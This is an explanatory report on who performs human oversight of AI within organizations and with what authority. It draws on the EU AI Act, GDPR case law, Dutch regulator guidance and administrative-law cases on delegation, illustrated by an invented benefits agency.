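# Who Performs Human Oversight of AI Inside Organizations, and With What Discretion

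## The person named, the person who reviews and the person who answers for it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people monitor what an AI system produces or does and are able to understand, correct or stop it. Organizations rely on oversight where a system's mistakes could leave someone without a welfare payment, a job or a correct diagnosis, and some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require it. The rules usually say that a human must take part, but they are often vaguer about which human. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists unclear roles as one reason researchers and practitioners struggle to design oversight or to tell whether it works.

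### Three roles in a benefits agency

An invented example shows how the roles differ. A benefits agency uses an AI system that flags 12,000 claims a month as probably overpaid and recommends cutting or stopping the payment. The agency's policy names a director as the system's overseer. Five caseworkers each review 2,400 flags a month. When a caseworker agrees with a flag, the recommendation takes effect. A caseworker who disagrees must write down why and send the claim to a team leader, and the recommendation stands unless the team leader agrees to overrule it.

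The director is the *accountable officer*, the person whom the organization formally names as responsible for a system or for the decisions it makes with that system. The caseworkers are *reviewers*, who look at individual outputs, in this case before they take effect. The team leader is an *authoriser*, someone whose approval a reviewer needs before a disagreement has effect. An *override* is a human decision that departs from the system's recommendation. A caseworker here can propose one but needs the team leader's approval to make it. The agency is the *deployer*, the organization that uses the system, as distinct from the *provider*, which built it.

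Authorisers do not always appear on the organization chart. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Client advisers had formal authority to change the category. But some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions. In those offices, the manager had become an authoriser who usually refused.

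One person can also hold all three roles. A radiologist who reads a scan with an AI tool, corrects the tool's draft and signs the report needs nobody's approval and answers for the result. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers and users are roles rather than individuals, so the same radiologist can be both. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with many steps, put ordinary users in a similar position by asking them to approve actions along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this blurs the line between user and overseer. Someone who runs such an agent alone reviews and authorises its actions, and probably gets the blame if they go wrong.

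An organization may also have no one who can oversee the system effectively. Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer can intervene only with both the understanding to recognize that something is wrong and the control to act on it. In the benefits agency, different people hold these. The director can suspend the system but does not see the claims, and the caseworkers who do see them cannot depart from the system on their own. The team leader can approve a departure, but only for claims that a caseworker has sent up, so a wrong flag that a caseworker confirms never reaches anyone with the power to stop it. Naming more overseers does not necessarily help. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down who did what in a hiring case, they found a risk that responsibility would be lost between two people who were both formally overseers.

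### Approving, monitoring and governing

Human oversight of an AI system can mean quite different jobs. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* name three approaches: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* describes human-in-the-loop as a person approving each decision before anyone acts on it, and human-on-the-loop as people monitoring the system's behaviour and outputs in real time. Human-in-command is broader. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a Polish legal commentary, interprets it as including decisions about when and how to use the system at all.

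In the benefits agency, caseworkers approve outputs one at a time. Someone could also monitor the outputs as a whole, for instance by checking whether the system has begun to flag far more claims from one region than before. Governing the system means deciding whether the agency should use it, for which claims, and what staff must do before a payment stops.

These tasks call for different levels of seniority. Approving an output takes knowledge of the case and a few minutes to review it, and a caseworker who handles such claims every day may have more of that knowledge than a director. Monitoring a stream of outputs takes data about many cases and some skill with numbers. A caseworker looking at one file cannot see that the system is wrong twice as often about people with irregular earnings. Governing takes a rank high enough to change a procedure or abandon a system the organization has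 paid for.

Gaube and colleagues' radiology example divides the work roughly as follows. A radiologist spots a false result and changes the report for that patient. Clinical safety officers review patterns across many patients. A governance committee can limit the AI tool to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor. Gaube and colleagues use "real-time oversight" for work on single outputs and "systemic oversight" for work on patterns and redesign. They add a compliance layer for people who enforce regulations and contracts.

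The EDPS concentrates on real-time oversight and considers it the most consequential kind, because the operator can still act before an output takes effect. Where the volume is too great for that, it discusses having people review a sample of decisions. Sampling takes less work, but the review usually happens after the decision has taken effect, and people whose cases fall outside the sample may live with an error that nobody noticed. Gaube and colleagues give more weight to slower work on aggregate data, which can prevent future harm that no single case reveals. Both positions are reasonable, but they concern different harms. At the benefits agency, the director may therefore be governing the system well while nobody properly reviews individual claims, or the other way round.

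### What the human is there to do

The authority a person needs also depends on their purpose. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, defines a human in the loop as an individual involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision, and lists nine roles lawmakers might want that person to serve. One person can serve several roles at once, and not all are meant to make decisions more accurate.

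| Role | What the human is there for | What the human needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix factual errors, allow for unusual circumstances, counter bias | Power to change the result |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Control in an emergency |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Insight into how the system reached it |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person whom the decision affects | Presence on a strong view; a real function on a weaker one |
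| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Power, information, judgment and time, if blame is to be fair |
| Stand-in | Serve as a sign that somebody has done something about the risk | Presence |
| Friction | Slow the process down | A step that the system cannot skip |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | Presence |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Access to the system |

Crootof and colleagues state several of these requirements explicitly. A person assigned to correct errors must be able to change the system's result. A person who gives a real explanation of a decision needs insight into it but no power to alter it. Warm-body roles require only that someone be there. For resilience, friction and interface roles, the requirement follows from the job. Opinions differ on the dignitary role. The strong view holds that a human's involvement is respectful in itself, while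 the weaker view holds that it matters because the human does something useful, such as hearing the claimant's side.

Most people think of human oversight as corrective, and some evidence suggests that this role can matter. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93 percent of the accusations made without human involvement were wrong, compared with 44 percent of those a human had reviewed. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others, so the reviewers may not account for the whole gap. An error rate of 44 percent is also poor for a process that ends with the state taking money from wages and tax refunds.

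When an organization decides who is accountable, it can most easily mistake a person who was merely present for one who had authority. Crootof and colleagues accept that a human may legitimately answer for a decision if they had the power, information, judgment and time to make it. They borrow the term "liability sponge" for a person who takes on legal and moral blame, sometimes without real influence over the outcome. Such a person can also act as a "moral crumple zone", protecting the system's reputation and the people who designed, bought or deployed it. Under the benefits agency's policy, the director answers for wrongly stopped payments. But the log records which caseworker confirmed the flag, and an inquiry that starts from the log may never reach the director.

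In *Crediting Humans*, a study of consumer lending, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) proposed adding a role for handling special cases and broadening the understanding of resilience. Neither list specifies who the human should be. Crootof and colleagues explicitly do not address what abilities and training the person must have, though they note that among humans in the loop, "some are managers, and some are peons."

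### Those who introduce a system and those who work with it

Reviewers may also have more influence than anyone planned for, as Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) argue in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*. They distinguish a *strategic decision-maker*, who introduces an algorithm to achieve a goal for society, from a *practical decision-maker*, who receives the algorithm's recommendation about an individual and makes the final decision. Their example is an employment service whose algorithm predicts job seekers' chances and recommends, say, paying for a course. The practical decision-maker knows the labour market but is no expert in algorithms. Many people fill this role, each perhaps covering a different region.

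Züger and colleagues apply the same distinction to banks, where boards of directors are the strategic decision-makers and front-desk advisers are the practical ones. In the benefits agency, the strategic decision-maker is the director, or whoever bought the system. The caseworkers and the team leader share the practical role, since neither can complete an override without the other.

Tschiatschek and colleagues put the problem in a simple formula. The strategic decision-maker prefers the algorithm *A* with the highest value of

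F(A) = g(A) + w₁ρ₁(A) + … + wₗρₗ(A)

where *g* measures how well the algorithm meets its main objective, each *ρ* is a statistic about society, such as unemployment among women, and each *w* is the weight that the decision-maker gives to that statistic. But citizens receive whatever the reviewers make of the algorithm's recommendations. If reviewers can change anything they like, the strategic decision-maker has no control over the values that come out. Suppose reviewers can change only a small fraction of cases. Tschiatschek and colleagues prove that there are still situations in which a strategic decision-maker who ignores them picks the wrong algorithm. A cautious one would work out, for every algorithm, the worst set of decisions that reviewers could turn it into, and then choose the algorithm whose worst case is least bad.

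They also ran experiments on the Boston housing dataset, which has 506 entries, using simple statistical models in place of human decision-makers. The models had to predict whether house values were above the median without favouring or disfavouring areas by racial make-up or property tax. Widely different weightings of those two fairness aims produced decisions that differed in at most 1 percent of cases. A reviewer free to change one decision in a hundred could therefore replace the strategic decision-maker's priorities with quite different ones. In the benefits agency, that would be 120 flagged claims a month.

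In another test, simulated reviewers each handled one part of the population and corrected some decisions to match the recorded answer. Accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.55, but the measure of racial imbalance worsened from 6.65 to 7.99. The change in imbalance is only suggestive, because both imbalance figures have standard errors of nearly 0.6, and housing data cannot show how caseworkers behave. But in casework too, reviewers can be right about each case and still undo an aim that is visible only across all the cases.

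*Discretion is* the freedom to choose among courses of action. Rules may grant it, or it may exist only in practice, as scholars of public administration have long observed of street-level bureaucrats, the public workers who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over their cases. A caseworker who is not allowed to override the system can still decide how long to spend on each flag, from a glance to twenty minutes.

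### An argument in five claims

The benefits agency invites the suspicion that a director's name on a policy proves very little. As an argument, the suspicion runs like this:

1. Rules assign oversight to people with competence and authority.
2. The volume of outputs pushes the actual reviewing down the hierarchy.
3. The people who review lack the time or the power to disagree with the system.
4. They therefore miss errors that the named overseer had a duty to catch.
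5. The formal assignment of an overseer therefore does not show, on its own, that oversight exists.

The claim about rules is about what legal and company texts call for. For example, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks whether a human has the "authority, discretion and competence" to alter a decision. We would need evidence from actual workplaces to know whether reviewing moves down the hierarchy and whether reviewers miss errors as a result, and the answers may differ between a benefits office, a hospital and an AI company.

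Lack of time and lack of authority are separate failings, though the argument joins them. The Polish advisers had excessive caseloads, but some also had managers who ruled out overrides, and more time would not have helped those advisers. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a recruiting manager who could read every candidate's answers and had been trained to review all the scores, yet only glanced at candidates the software had marked red before rejecting them. Giving this manager more authority would not have helped those candidates.

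An agency whose policy names a director may still have real oversight. If the five caseworkers are catching most of the bad flags, the agency has it, but the evidence would be in their work, not in the director's appointment. The argument also does not compare senior and junior reviewers. Reviewers may miss errors because they are junior and short of time, or because the errors are hard for anybody to see, in which case a director with the same 2,400 claims to review would miss them too.

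## What the law asks of a human overseer

The argument about the benefits agency starts from the claim that rules assign oversight to people with competence and authority. The European Union's AI Act does this in nearly those words, but it does not require the overseer to be senior, and it sets no limit on how many cases one person may review or how quickly. The EU's data protection law is stricter in one respect, because even a reviewer with full authority to disagree may not be enough to satisfy it.

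### The overseer in the AI Act

The AI Act divides the work between provider and deployer. Article 14 concerns how providers design high-risk systems, a category that includes AI for hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a consolidated text from July 2026, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people who oversee it to:

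- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies
- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and they depend largely on the product. A provider can build a working override button, but the deployer decides whether a caseworker may press it.

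Article 26(2) therefore matters more for who reviews. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The next paragraph of the European Commission's *Article 26* leaves deployers free to organize their own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures. Neither paragraph mentions rank or caseload. "Support" could well include enough time, but the article does not define the term.

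The benefits agency would probably fit the text best by assigning oversight to the caseworkers and the team leader together. Assigning it to the director alone would be hard to reconcile with Article 14, since someone who never sees a claim can hardly decide "in any particular situation" to override the output. Assigning it to the caseworkers alone would leave out the authority that Article 26(2) requires. Whether the director could keep the duty and have subordinates carry it out is a separate, long-standing question in administrative law.

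Some deployers never make a choice. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, describes teams that point to an organizational chart and assume it proves compliance with Article 26(2). This is a practitioner's observation, not a survey finding. An organizational chart is poor evidence of compliance because it shows rank, which Article 26(2) does not require, and gives no information about training or support.

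The Act specifies a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people at a distance, for example by matching faces on a camera feed to a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A supervisor who only countersigns a colleague's conclusion does not seem to meet that standard. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In those fields, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

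### When the duties begin

None of these duties binds deployers yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to postpone its rules for high-risk systems, which had been due to apply from 2 August 2026. It did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

Under the amended *Article 113*, the rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, including the benefits agency's. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU product law already regulates, such as medical devices, according to *AI Act update*, a timeline from Luxembourg's industry federation, FEDIL. The timeline also lists a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for certain high-risk systems that public authorities use. Some of the public bodies whose decisions affect individuals most may therefore be among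 the last to comply.

The Omnibus also weakened a more general training duty. The original Article 4 required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Under the amendment, they need only take measures to support its development, partly because lawmakers considered the earlier duty a burden on small companies. Article 26(2) will still require overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary training, but only once it applies.

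### When a human step does not count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

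The human therefore has a different legal function here than in the AI Act, where oversight is a safeguard for a system that the deployer may use anyway. Under Article 22, human involvement can determine whether the prohibition applies, which gives organizations a reason to add a person to the process even if that person does nothing useful. Europe's data protection regulators anticipated this in their joint guidelines. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, quotes those guidelines, under which an organization cannot escape Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement" and oversight must be more than a token gesture.

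The EU Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023 in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt, and lenders use this score to decide on loans. The Court did not accept that SCHUFA only supplies information and the lender takes the decision. According to a Dutch government letter published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the country's senate, the Court ruled that Article 22 applies if the result of an application depends mainly on the score, even if a human takes the final decision.

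In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) interpret the judgment as setting a test of whether the final decision rested decisively on the automated one, even where the person responsible had both formal and substantive power to decide. Human review can therefore fail the test either because the reviewer isn't allowed to disagree with the score, or because the reviewer is allowed to disagree but the score determines the result in practice.

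A harder case is the reviewer who examines every file carefully and agrees with the system 98 percent of the time because the system is usually right. The override rate alone can't distinguish this reviewer from one who agrees out of habit. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, offers a sensible way to do so in *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025* (2025), the annexes to a letter to the Dutch tax administration. It considers human intervention meaningful if a person's assessment, not the computer's, determines the consequences. So a reviewer may agree with the system as often as the evidence supports it, provided they reach that conclusion themselves. But Laux and Ruschemeier consider it almost impossible for an outsider to show that a human really made a given decision.

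They also argue that complying with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act does not remove a decision from the scope of Article 22. The AI Act regulates how the provider designs the system and how the deployer organizes oversight, whereas the Court considered the whole process of granting or refusing a loan. An agency could train its caseworkers, give them authority, warn them about automation bias and still be making automated decisions.

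### Time, hierarchy and the freedom to disagree

The Dutch authority covers the reviewer's working conditions in more detail than either EU law. It consulted on draft guidance in March 2025, published the final version that July, and restated the main requirements in an August letter to the tax administration. An employee needs access to all the relevant information, including anything the affected person can add, and must understand at least in outline how the tool reaches its results. The employee must also be able to override the algorithm, and must do so when necessary. If time pressure or a confusing system hinders this, the decision may still count as "solely automated".

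That last point gives time a legal significance it does not have in the text of the AI Act. But the authority sets no minimum, and the consultation draft says that no single amount of time is ideal for every decision. The draft instead suggests that organizations find out how long reviewers usually have, how many assessments they complete a day and whether they have a daily quota. It warns that a culture of efficiency can leave reviewers without enough time, or discourage them from using the time they have.

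The draft distinguishes between having the authority to correct a system and being able to use that authority in practice. In one of its examples, a manager receives an automated alert that an employee is underperforming. The manager sees at once that the alert concerns the wrong employee but cannot correct it, because nobody has ever explained how to change anything in the system. Reviewers lower down may not feel free to contradict the algorithm, even when the rules allow it, if their organization is strongly hierarchical or punishes mistakes harshly.

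In its draft, the authority says that organizations should not punish reviewers for a mistaken override but must still be able to check the quality of their work. These aims are in tension, and the authority acknowledges that monitoring can make reviewers less willing to question an algorithm. It also insists that responsibility must not rest with the reviewer alone. Where one person cannot master both the subject and the algorithm, it suggests a team in which caseworkers decide with help from colleagues who understand the technology.

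The timing of the review matters too. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) had advised the Dutch government that agencies needed no special law to use automated tools to select cases for checking, provided that, among other conditions, significant consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. The August letter rejects the idea that a human check after the decision would do just as well. A right of appeal to a person can be a valuable safeguard, but it does not make the original decision a human one.

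The letter also shows that an organization may not know whether it complies. The tax administration had more than 100 tools for selecting cases, few of which involved machine learning. It reported human intervention for more than three quarters of the tools and none for almost 15 percent, and it did not know about the small remainder. The authority did not accept the reported intervention as sufficient and told the tax administration to assess whether it was meaningful. It also told the tax administration to check whether the other tools led to automated decisions with significant effects. Some may not, and for those Article 22 does not require human intervention.

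In September 2025, the EDPS similarly listed the belief that human operators have the authority to decide as one of the flawed assumptions about oversight. Operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. The EDPS cites the algorithm that England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used in 2020 to standardize school grades. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and even the regulator's External Advisory Group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied.

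Where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS recommends a presumption of automation, meaning that the deployer should treat the system as if it were operating autonomously and design the oversight accordingly. The EDPS expressly does not offer this practical advice as legal interpretation, but it would be a prudent starting point for any organization worried about SCHUFA.

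### Who must counter automation bias

Article 14 requires the provider to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this explicit duty should not fall on the provider alone. Automation bias can result from the design of the interface, which the provider controls, but also from fatigue, training, workload, the difficulty of the task and the social environment, most of which depend on the deployer. The provider of the benefits agency's system could put a warning on every screen, but each caseworker would still have 2,400 flags to review a month.

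Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier think the deployer has a duty to address it, because the "necessary" competence, training and support in Article 26(2) should be read together with Article 14. They present this as a plausible interpretation, not settled law. It seems the better reading, since otherwise only the provider would have an explicit duty, and the provider cannot change the overseer's caseload.

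Even then, the duty might achieve little. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will simply notify overseers that automation bias exists. They distinguish awareness from prevention, since a lighter workload can make the bias less likely without making anyone more aware of it. Overseers who are pushed to distrust the system may also start to reject correct outputs.

Enforcement would be difficult because one wrongly confirmed flag does not show that a caseworker deferred to the machine. People also make mistakes on their own. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of oversight, including the time stamps on decisions. A log of fifty flags confirmed in ten minutes would be stronger evidence of deference than a single error.

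Sometimes it is unclear what the overseer should have concluded. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80 percent of the best-performing group's. The system then selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the women's rate is 75 percent of the men's. The overseer has numerical evidence of unfairness by the provider's measure. But the overseer or a supervisor will often have discretion over whether the organization treats the result as unfair, and EU discrimination law does not necessarily follow the provider's threshold.

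Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the AI Act refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. They chose standards partly because they thought the Act was unlikely to be amended soon. Lawmakers amended it a year later but did not add a duty for deployers to counter automation bias.

### Rank in the British, American and Canadian rules

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement". The Act allows more such decisions than Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, as long as people can contest the result and obtain human intervention. To judge whether involvement is meaningful, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) looks at the reviewer's authority, discretion and competence, not their seniority.

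In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (M-25-21) governs federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects. Agencies must train the people who operate such systems and provide suitable human oversight. An agency that wants an exemption can get one from its chief AI officer, a senior official.

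Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts federal systems into four levels by impact and ties the rank of the approver to the level. At level III, a department's deputy head, its most senior civil servant, must approve the system before it operates. At level IV, the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, must approve it. At both levels, a human must make the final decision in each case, but the directive does not require that person to be senior.

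The Canadian and American rules thus require seniority only of the people who govern a system. A junior caseworker with training, time and real authority could review individual cases under any of these rules. The claim that the rules assign oversight to people with competence and authority is well supported for the AI Act, but less fully for the others.

| Instrument | Rank | Competence | Authority | Time per case | Caseload |
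|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Open | "Necessary" competence and training | "Necessary" authority; two verifiers for remote biometric identification | Open | Open |
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | Open | Open in the article itself | Power to decide is not enough if the score determines the result | Open | Open |
| Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, guidance | Open, with a warning about hierarchy | Able to take the decision and understand the algorithm in outline | Able to go against the algorithm in practice | Enough for the decision; no figure | Organizations should examine daily numbers and quotas; no limit |
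| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Open | Open in the Act; the ICO's test includes it | "Meaningful" involvement; the ICO's test includes authority | Open | Open |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Chief AI officer for waivers | Training for operators | Oversight suitable to the use | Open | Open |
| Canadian directive | Deputy head or Treasury Board to approve high-impact systems | Training at higher impact levels | Human makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Open | Open |

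## When subordinates may decide in a superior's name

If the law gives the benefits agency's director the power to stop payments, can the caseworkers use it on the director's behalf? Courts faced this question long before AI, because statutes often assign thousands of decisions to one minister or agency head. The US Supreme Court first required the official who decides to consider the evidence, then made it very hard for anyone to check whether the official had done so. English judges instead held that a civil servant's decision counts as the minister's own.

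### Morgan and the duty to consider the evidence

In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), businesses challenged an order by the US Secretary of Agriculture that set the rates they could charge. They had a legal right to a hearing, and they complained that the Secretary had made the order without hearing their oral arguments or reading their briefs. The Supreme Court agreed with them on the principle that "the one who decides must hear."

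The Secretary did not have to be present for the testimony. *Participation of Senate-Confirmed Officials in Administrative Adjudication* (Gluth, Graboyes and Selin, 2024), a report to the Administrative Conference of the United States, quotes the Court as allowing an examiner to take the evidence and "competent subordinates" to sift and analyse it. But the officer who made the decision had to "consider and appraise the evidence" that justified it.

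The legal scholar Daniel Gifford later pointed out that this requirement is hard to apply. If assistants have already analysed the evidence, it is unclear in what sense the Secretary weighs it personally. Perhaps the Court was thinking of a judge with law clerks. A Secretary who supervises assistants closely and discusses their conclusions could be said to decide as such a judge does, but an outsider would struggle to distinguish this from a Secretary signing what the department has decided.

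The case returned to the Supreme Court several times. The Secretary's written answers revealed that he had conferred with department staff off the record and adopted findings they had prepared. The Court condemned this in 1938. A lower court then let the businesses question him under oath about how he had reached his decision. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled that he should not have been questioned this way, just as a judge should not be. The duty to consider the evidence remained, but a breach became very difficult to prove.

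Few department heads could have met the duty in every case. A congressman remarked in 1939 that if the Secretary of Agriculture read each record himself, "it would take all his time". The 1941 report of the Attorney General's Committee on Administrative Procedure, which influenced the main American statute on agency decisions, proposed that departments with a single head abandon "all pretense" that the head considers each case. Designated officials would instead do the work personally and make the final decision. A head who did review a case would also have to decide it personally, with assistants who were "aides and not substitutes".

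### Carltona and the official who acts as the minister

*Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943) arose from the wartime requisition of a factory. Lord Greene, in the English Court of Appeal, reasoned that ministers' functions were "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them". Responsible officials therefore normally exercise those functions under the minister's authority.

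Daly (2020) explains in *Escape from Carltona* that the law regards the civil servant as the minister's alter ego. When Parliament names the minister as the decision-maker and an official decides, the decision is legally the minister's own. In *R v Skinner* (1968), a case about the approval of a breathalyser, the court said this was "not strictly a matter of delegation", because the official acts as the minister.

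Someone who delegates a power must normally keep enough control for the decision to remain recognizably their own. The Bar Council's *Medieval institutions and god-like technology*, a 2020 essay by Illingworth, notes that this requirement does not apply under Carltona. The minister need not read the file or approve the result. Carltona also avoids the difficulty in *Morgan*, because the civil servant who studied the evidence makes the decision and nobody has to pretend that the minister weighed the evidence.

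A minister cannot let just any official decide on their behalf. In *Oladehinde* (1991), people facing deportation objected that immigration officials had made the decision for the Home Secretary. Lord Griffiths accepted the arrangement but said that the official must be "of suitable seniority" and someone for whom the Home Secretary accepts responsibility. In the court below, Lord Donaldson had suggested that a court might also overturn an unreasonable choice to devolve a decision. Judges have since applied similar reasoning beyond ministers, to chiefs of police. Whether it would cover the benefits agency's director would depend on the statute that set up the agency.

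### Adams and the decision a minister must take personally

Sometimes even a junior minister may not decide in a superior's name. In the 1970s the British government interned Gerry Adams, later a prominent Sinn Féin politician, under a power to detain terrorism suspects indefinitely. He was twice convicted of trying to escape. Government papers released decades later showed that officials had doubted at the time whether his detention was lawful, because a junior minister had authorized it and the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland had not considered it personally.

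In *R v Adams* (2020) the UK Supreme Court unanimously held that Adams's detention was unlawful and quashed his convictions. Lord Kerr relied mainly on the legislation, which allowed a junior minister to sign a detention order but only the Secretary of State to make one. He also considered the power "momentous", since it could deprive someone of their liberty indefinitely. Making these decisions personally would not have overwhelmed the Secretary of State, whose successor made them himself.

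Lord Kerr went on to doubt that courts should presume Carltona applies unless Parliament has excluded it. The case did not depend on this remark, and Daly considers the judgment traditional, because clear statutory language could always displace the doctrine. Illingworth worries that officials may not know which decisions are serious enough to need a minister, so they may send urgent cases upward out of caution and cause delay. Daly seems right about the result in *Adams*, where the statute's wording was enough to displace the doctrine, but Illingworth's concern is stronger where a statute does not indicate who must decide.

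### Davis and the requests that never reached the minister

In *Adams* a subordinate used a power that belonged to someone else. The officials in *Davis v Minister for Immigration* (2023) never used the minister's power at all. They decided which requests the minister would see. Administrative Law Matters' *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law* sets out how the arrangement worked and why Australia's High Court rejected it:

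1. Section 351 of Australia's Migration Act allowed the minister to replace a tribunal's decision with one more favourable to the applicant. The minister had to exercise this power personally and give Parliament reasons for doing so.
2. The minister had no duty to consider using the power, even if an applicant asked.
3. Ministerial guidelines told officials to close a request, without referring it, if they found no unique or exceptional circumstances.
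4. Officials applied the guidelines to two applicants, found nothing exceptional about either, and closed their requests. Neither request reached the minister.
5. The High Court held that this went beyond what the Act allowed. Only the minister could decide to use the power in the public interest, and only the minister could decide not to.

The second step makes the result look odd, because the minister could lawfully have ignored every request, including those that officials turned away. Three of the judges answered that the guidelines unlawfully had officials judge the merits of requests in the minister's place. This gave officials the "dispositive evaluation of the public interest", which the Act reserved for the minister.

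The minister could still have used objective criteria to sort requests. For instance, an official who closes a request because the tribunal has not yet ruled does not need to form a view of the public interest. But deciding whether someone's circumstances are exceptional takes judgment, and Justice Edelman objected that officials were applying "broad evaluative criteria".

The judges disagreed about how far sorting could go. The three who wrote jointly distinguished the procedural decision whether to consider a request from the decision on its merits. They gave the minister fairly wide room to limit which requests would be considered, while Justice Gordon gave less. Justice Edelman likened the distinction to the "bureaucratese" of Sir Humphrey Appleby, the evasive civil servant in the comedy *Yes Minister*. Justice Steward dissented, calling the guidelines "a sensible administrative mechanism".

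*Davis* depends on a statute that reserved a power for one person, so it would not make every screening arrangement unlawful. But it distinguishes holding a power from controlling which cases reach the person who holds it. The same distinction applies in the benefits agency, where the team leader sees only the claims that caseworkers send up.

### How often senior officials take part

Gluth and colleagues examined 23 American federal programmes to find out how officials whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms take part in individual cases. Statutes typically give the power to decide to these officials. Their actual involvement followed four patterns:

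| Part played by Senate-confirmed officials | Examples |
|---|---|
| None, because a statute excludes it or the official has delegated the power | Visas; civilian contract disputes; Social Security benefits; animal health enforcement |
| None in practice, although the law allows it | Air and water pollution enforcement |
| Occasional review | Removal of immigrants; wages paid by federal contractors |
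| Frequent, routine review of appeals | Securities fraud; tax disputes; veterans' disability compensation; unfair import trade |

Gluth and colleagues chose the programmes for variety, so the patterns do not show what share of all federal decisions involves a senior official. The word "frequent" also needs some care, because the routine review of disability claims at the Department of Veterans Affairs comes from judges of a specialist appeals court. These judges need Senate confirmation, as the department's Secretary does, but their job is to decide cases. The Secretary also runs a health service for more than nine million people, and could personally attend to only a small fraction of the millions of claims the department decides each year.

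Even when agency heads review a case, their staff may do most of the reading. The law professor Russell Weaver studied 12 agencies for the Administrative Conference in 1993 and reported that at most agencies the head took "little part in the review process". Subordinates read the records and drafted decisions, then met the head, sometimes briefly, to discuss them. Gluth and colleagues found that staff still recommend outcomes and draft decisions for signature.

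Subordinates often also control which cases reach their superiors. Someone who loses a dispute over contractors' wages before the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board can request review by the Secretary of Labor. But the request goes to the Board, which refers the case only if a majority of its members agree. At the US patent office, a committee of at least 11 members advises the Director on which requests for review to accept.

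The patent office's arrangement followed *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that the Constitution required the Director to have the power to review patent judges' decisions. After the case returned to it, a lower court held that the Director could delegate the review.

Requiring senior officials to take part can delay decisions. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, lacked enough confirmed members to decide cases between January 2017 and March 2022, and a backlog of about 3,800 petitions built up. The Social Security Administration had acting heads for more than a third of its 28 years as an independent agency, but it never had to stop deciding claims because it lacked a confirmed one. Gluth and colleagues recommend delegating routine work, but they agree with the 1941 committee that a senior official who does take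 part should decide personally.

### Whether an algorithm can take the official's place

Courts had reasons to trust the subordinates in these cases. *Morgan* allowed "competent" subordinates to analyse evidence, and *Oladehinde* required them to be suitably senior and the minister to accept responsibility. A superior could also ask a subordinate to explain a conclusion, even if a court would not question the superior. These reasons apply differently depending on whether an official consults an AI system or the system does the official's work.

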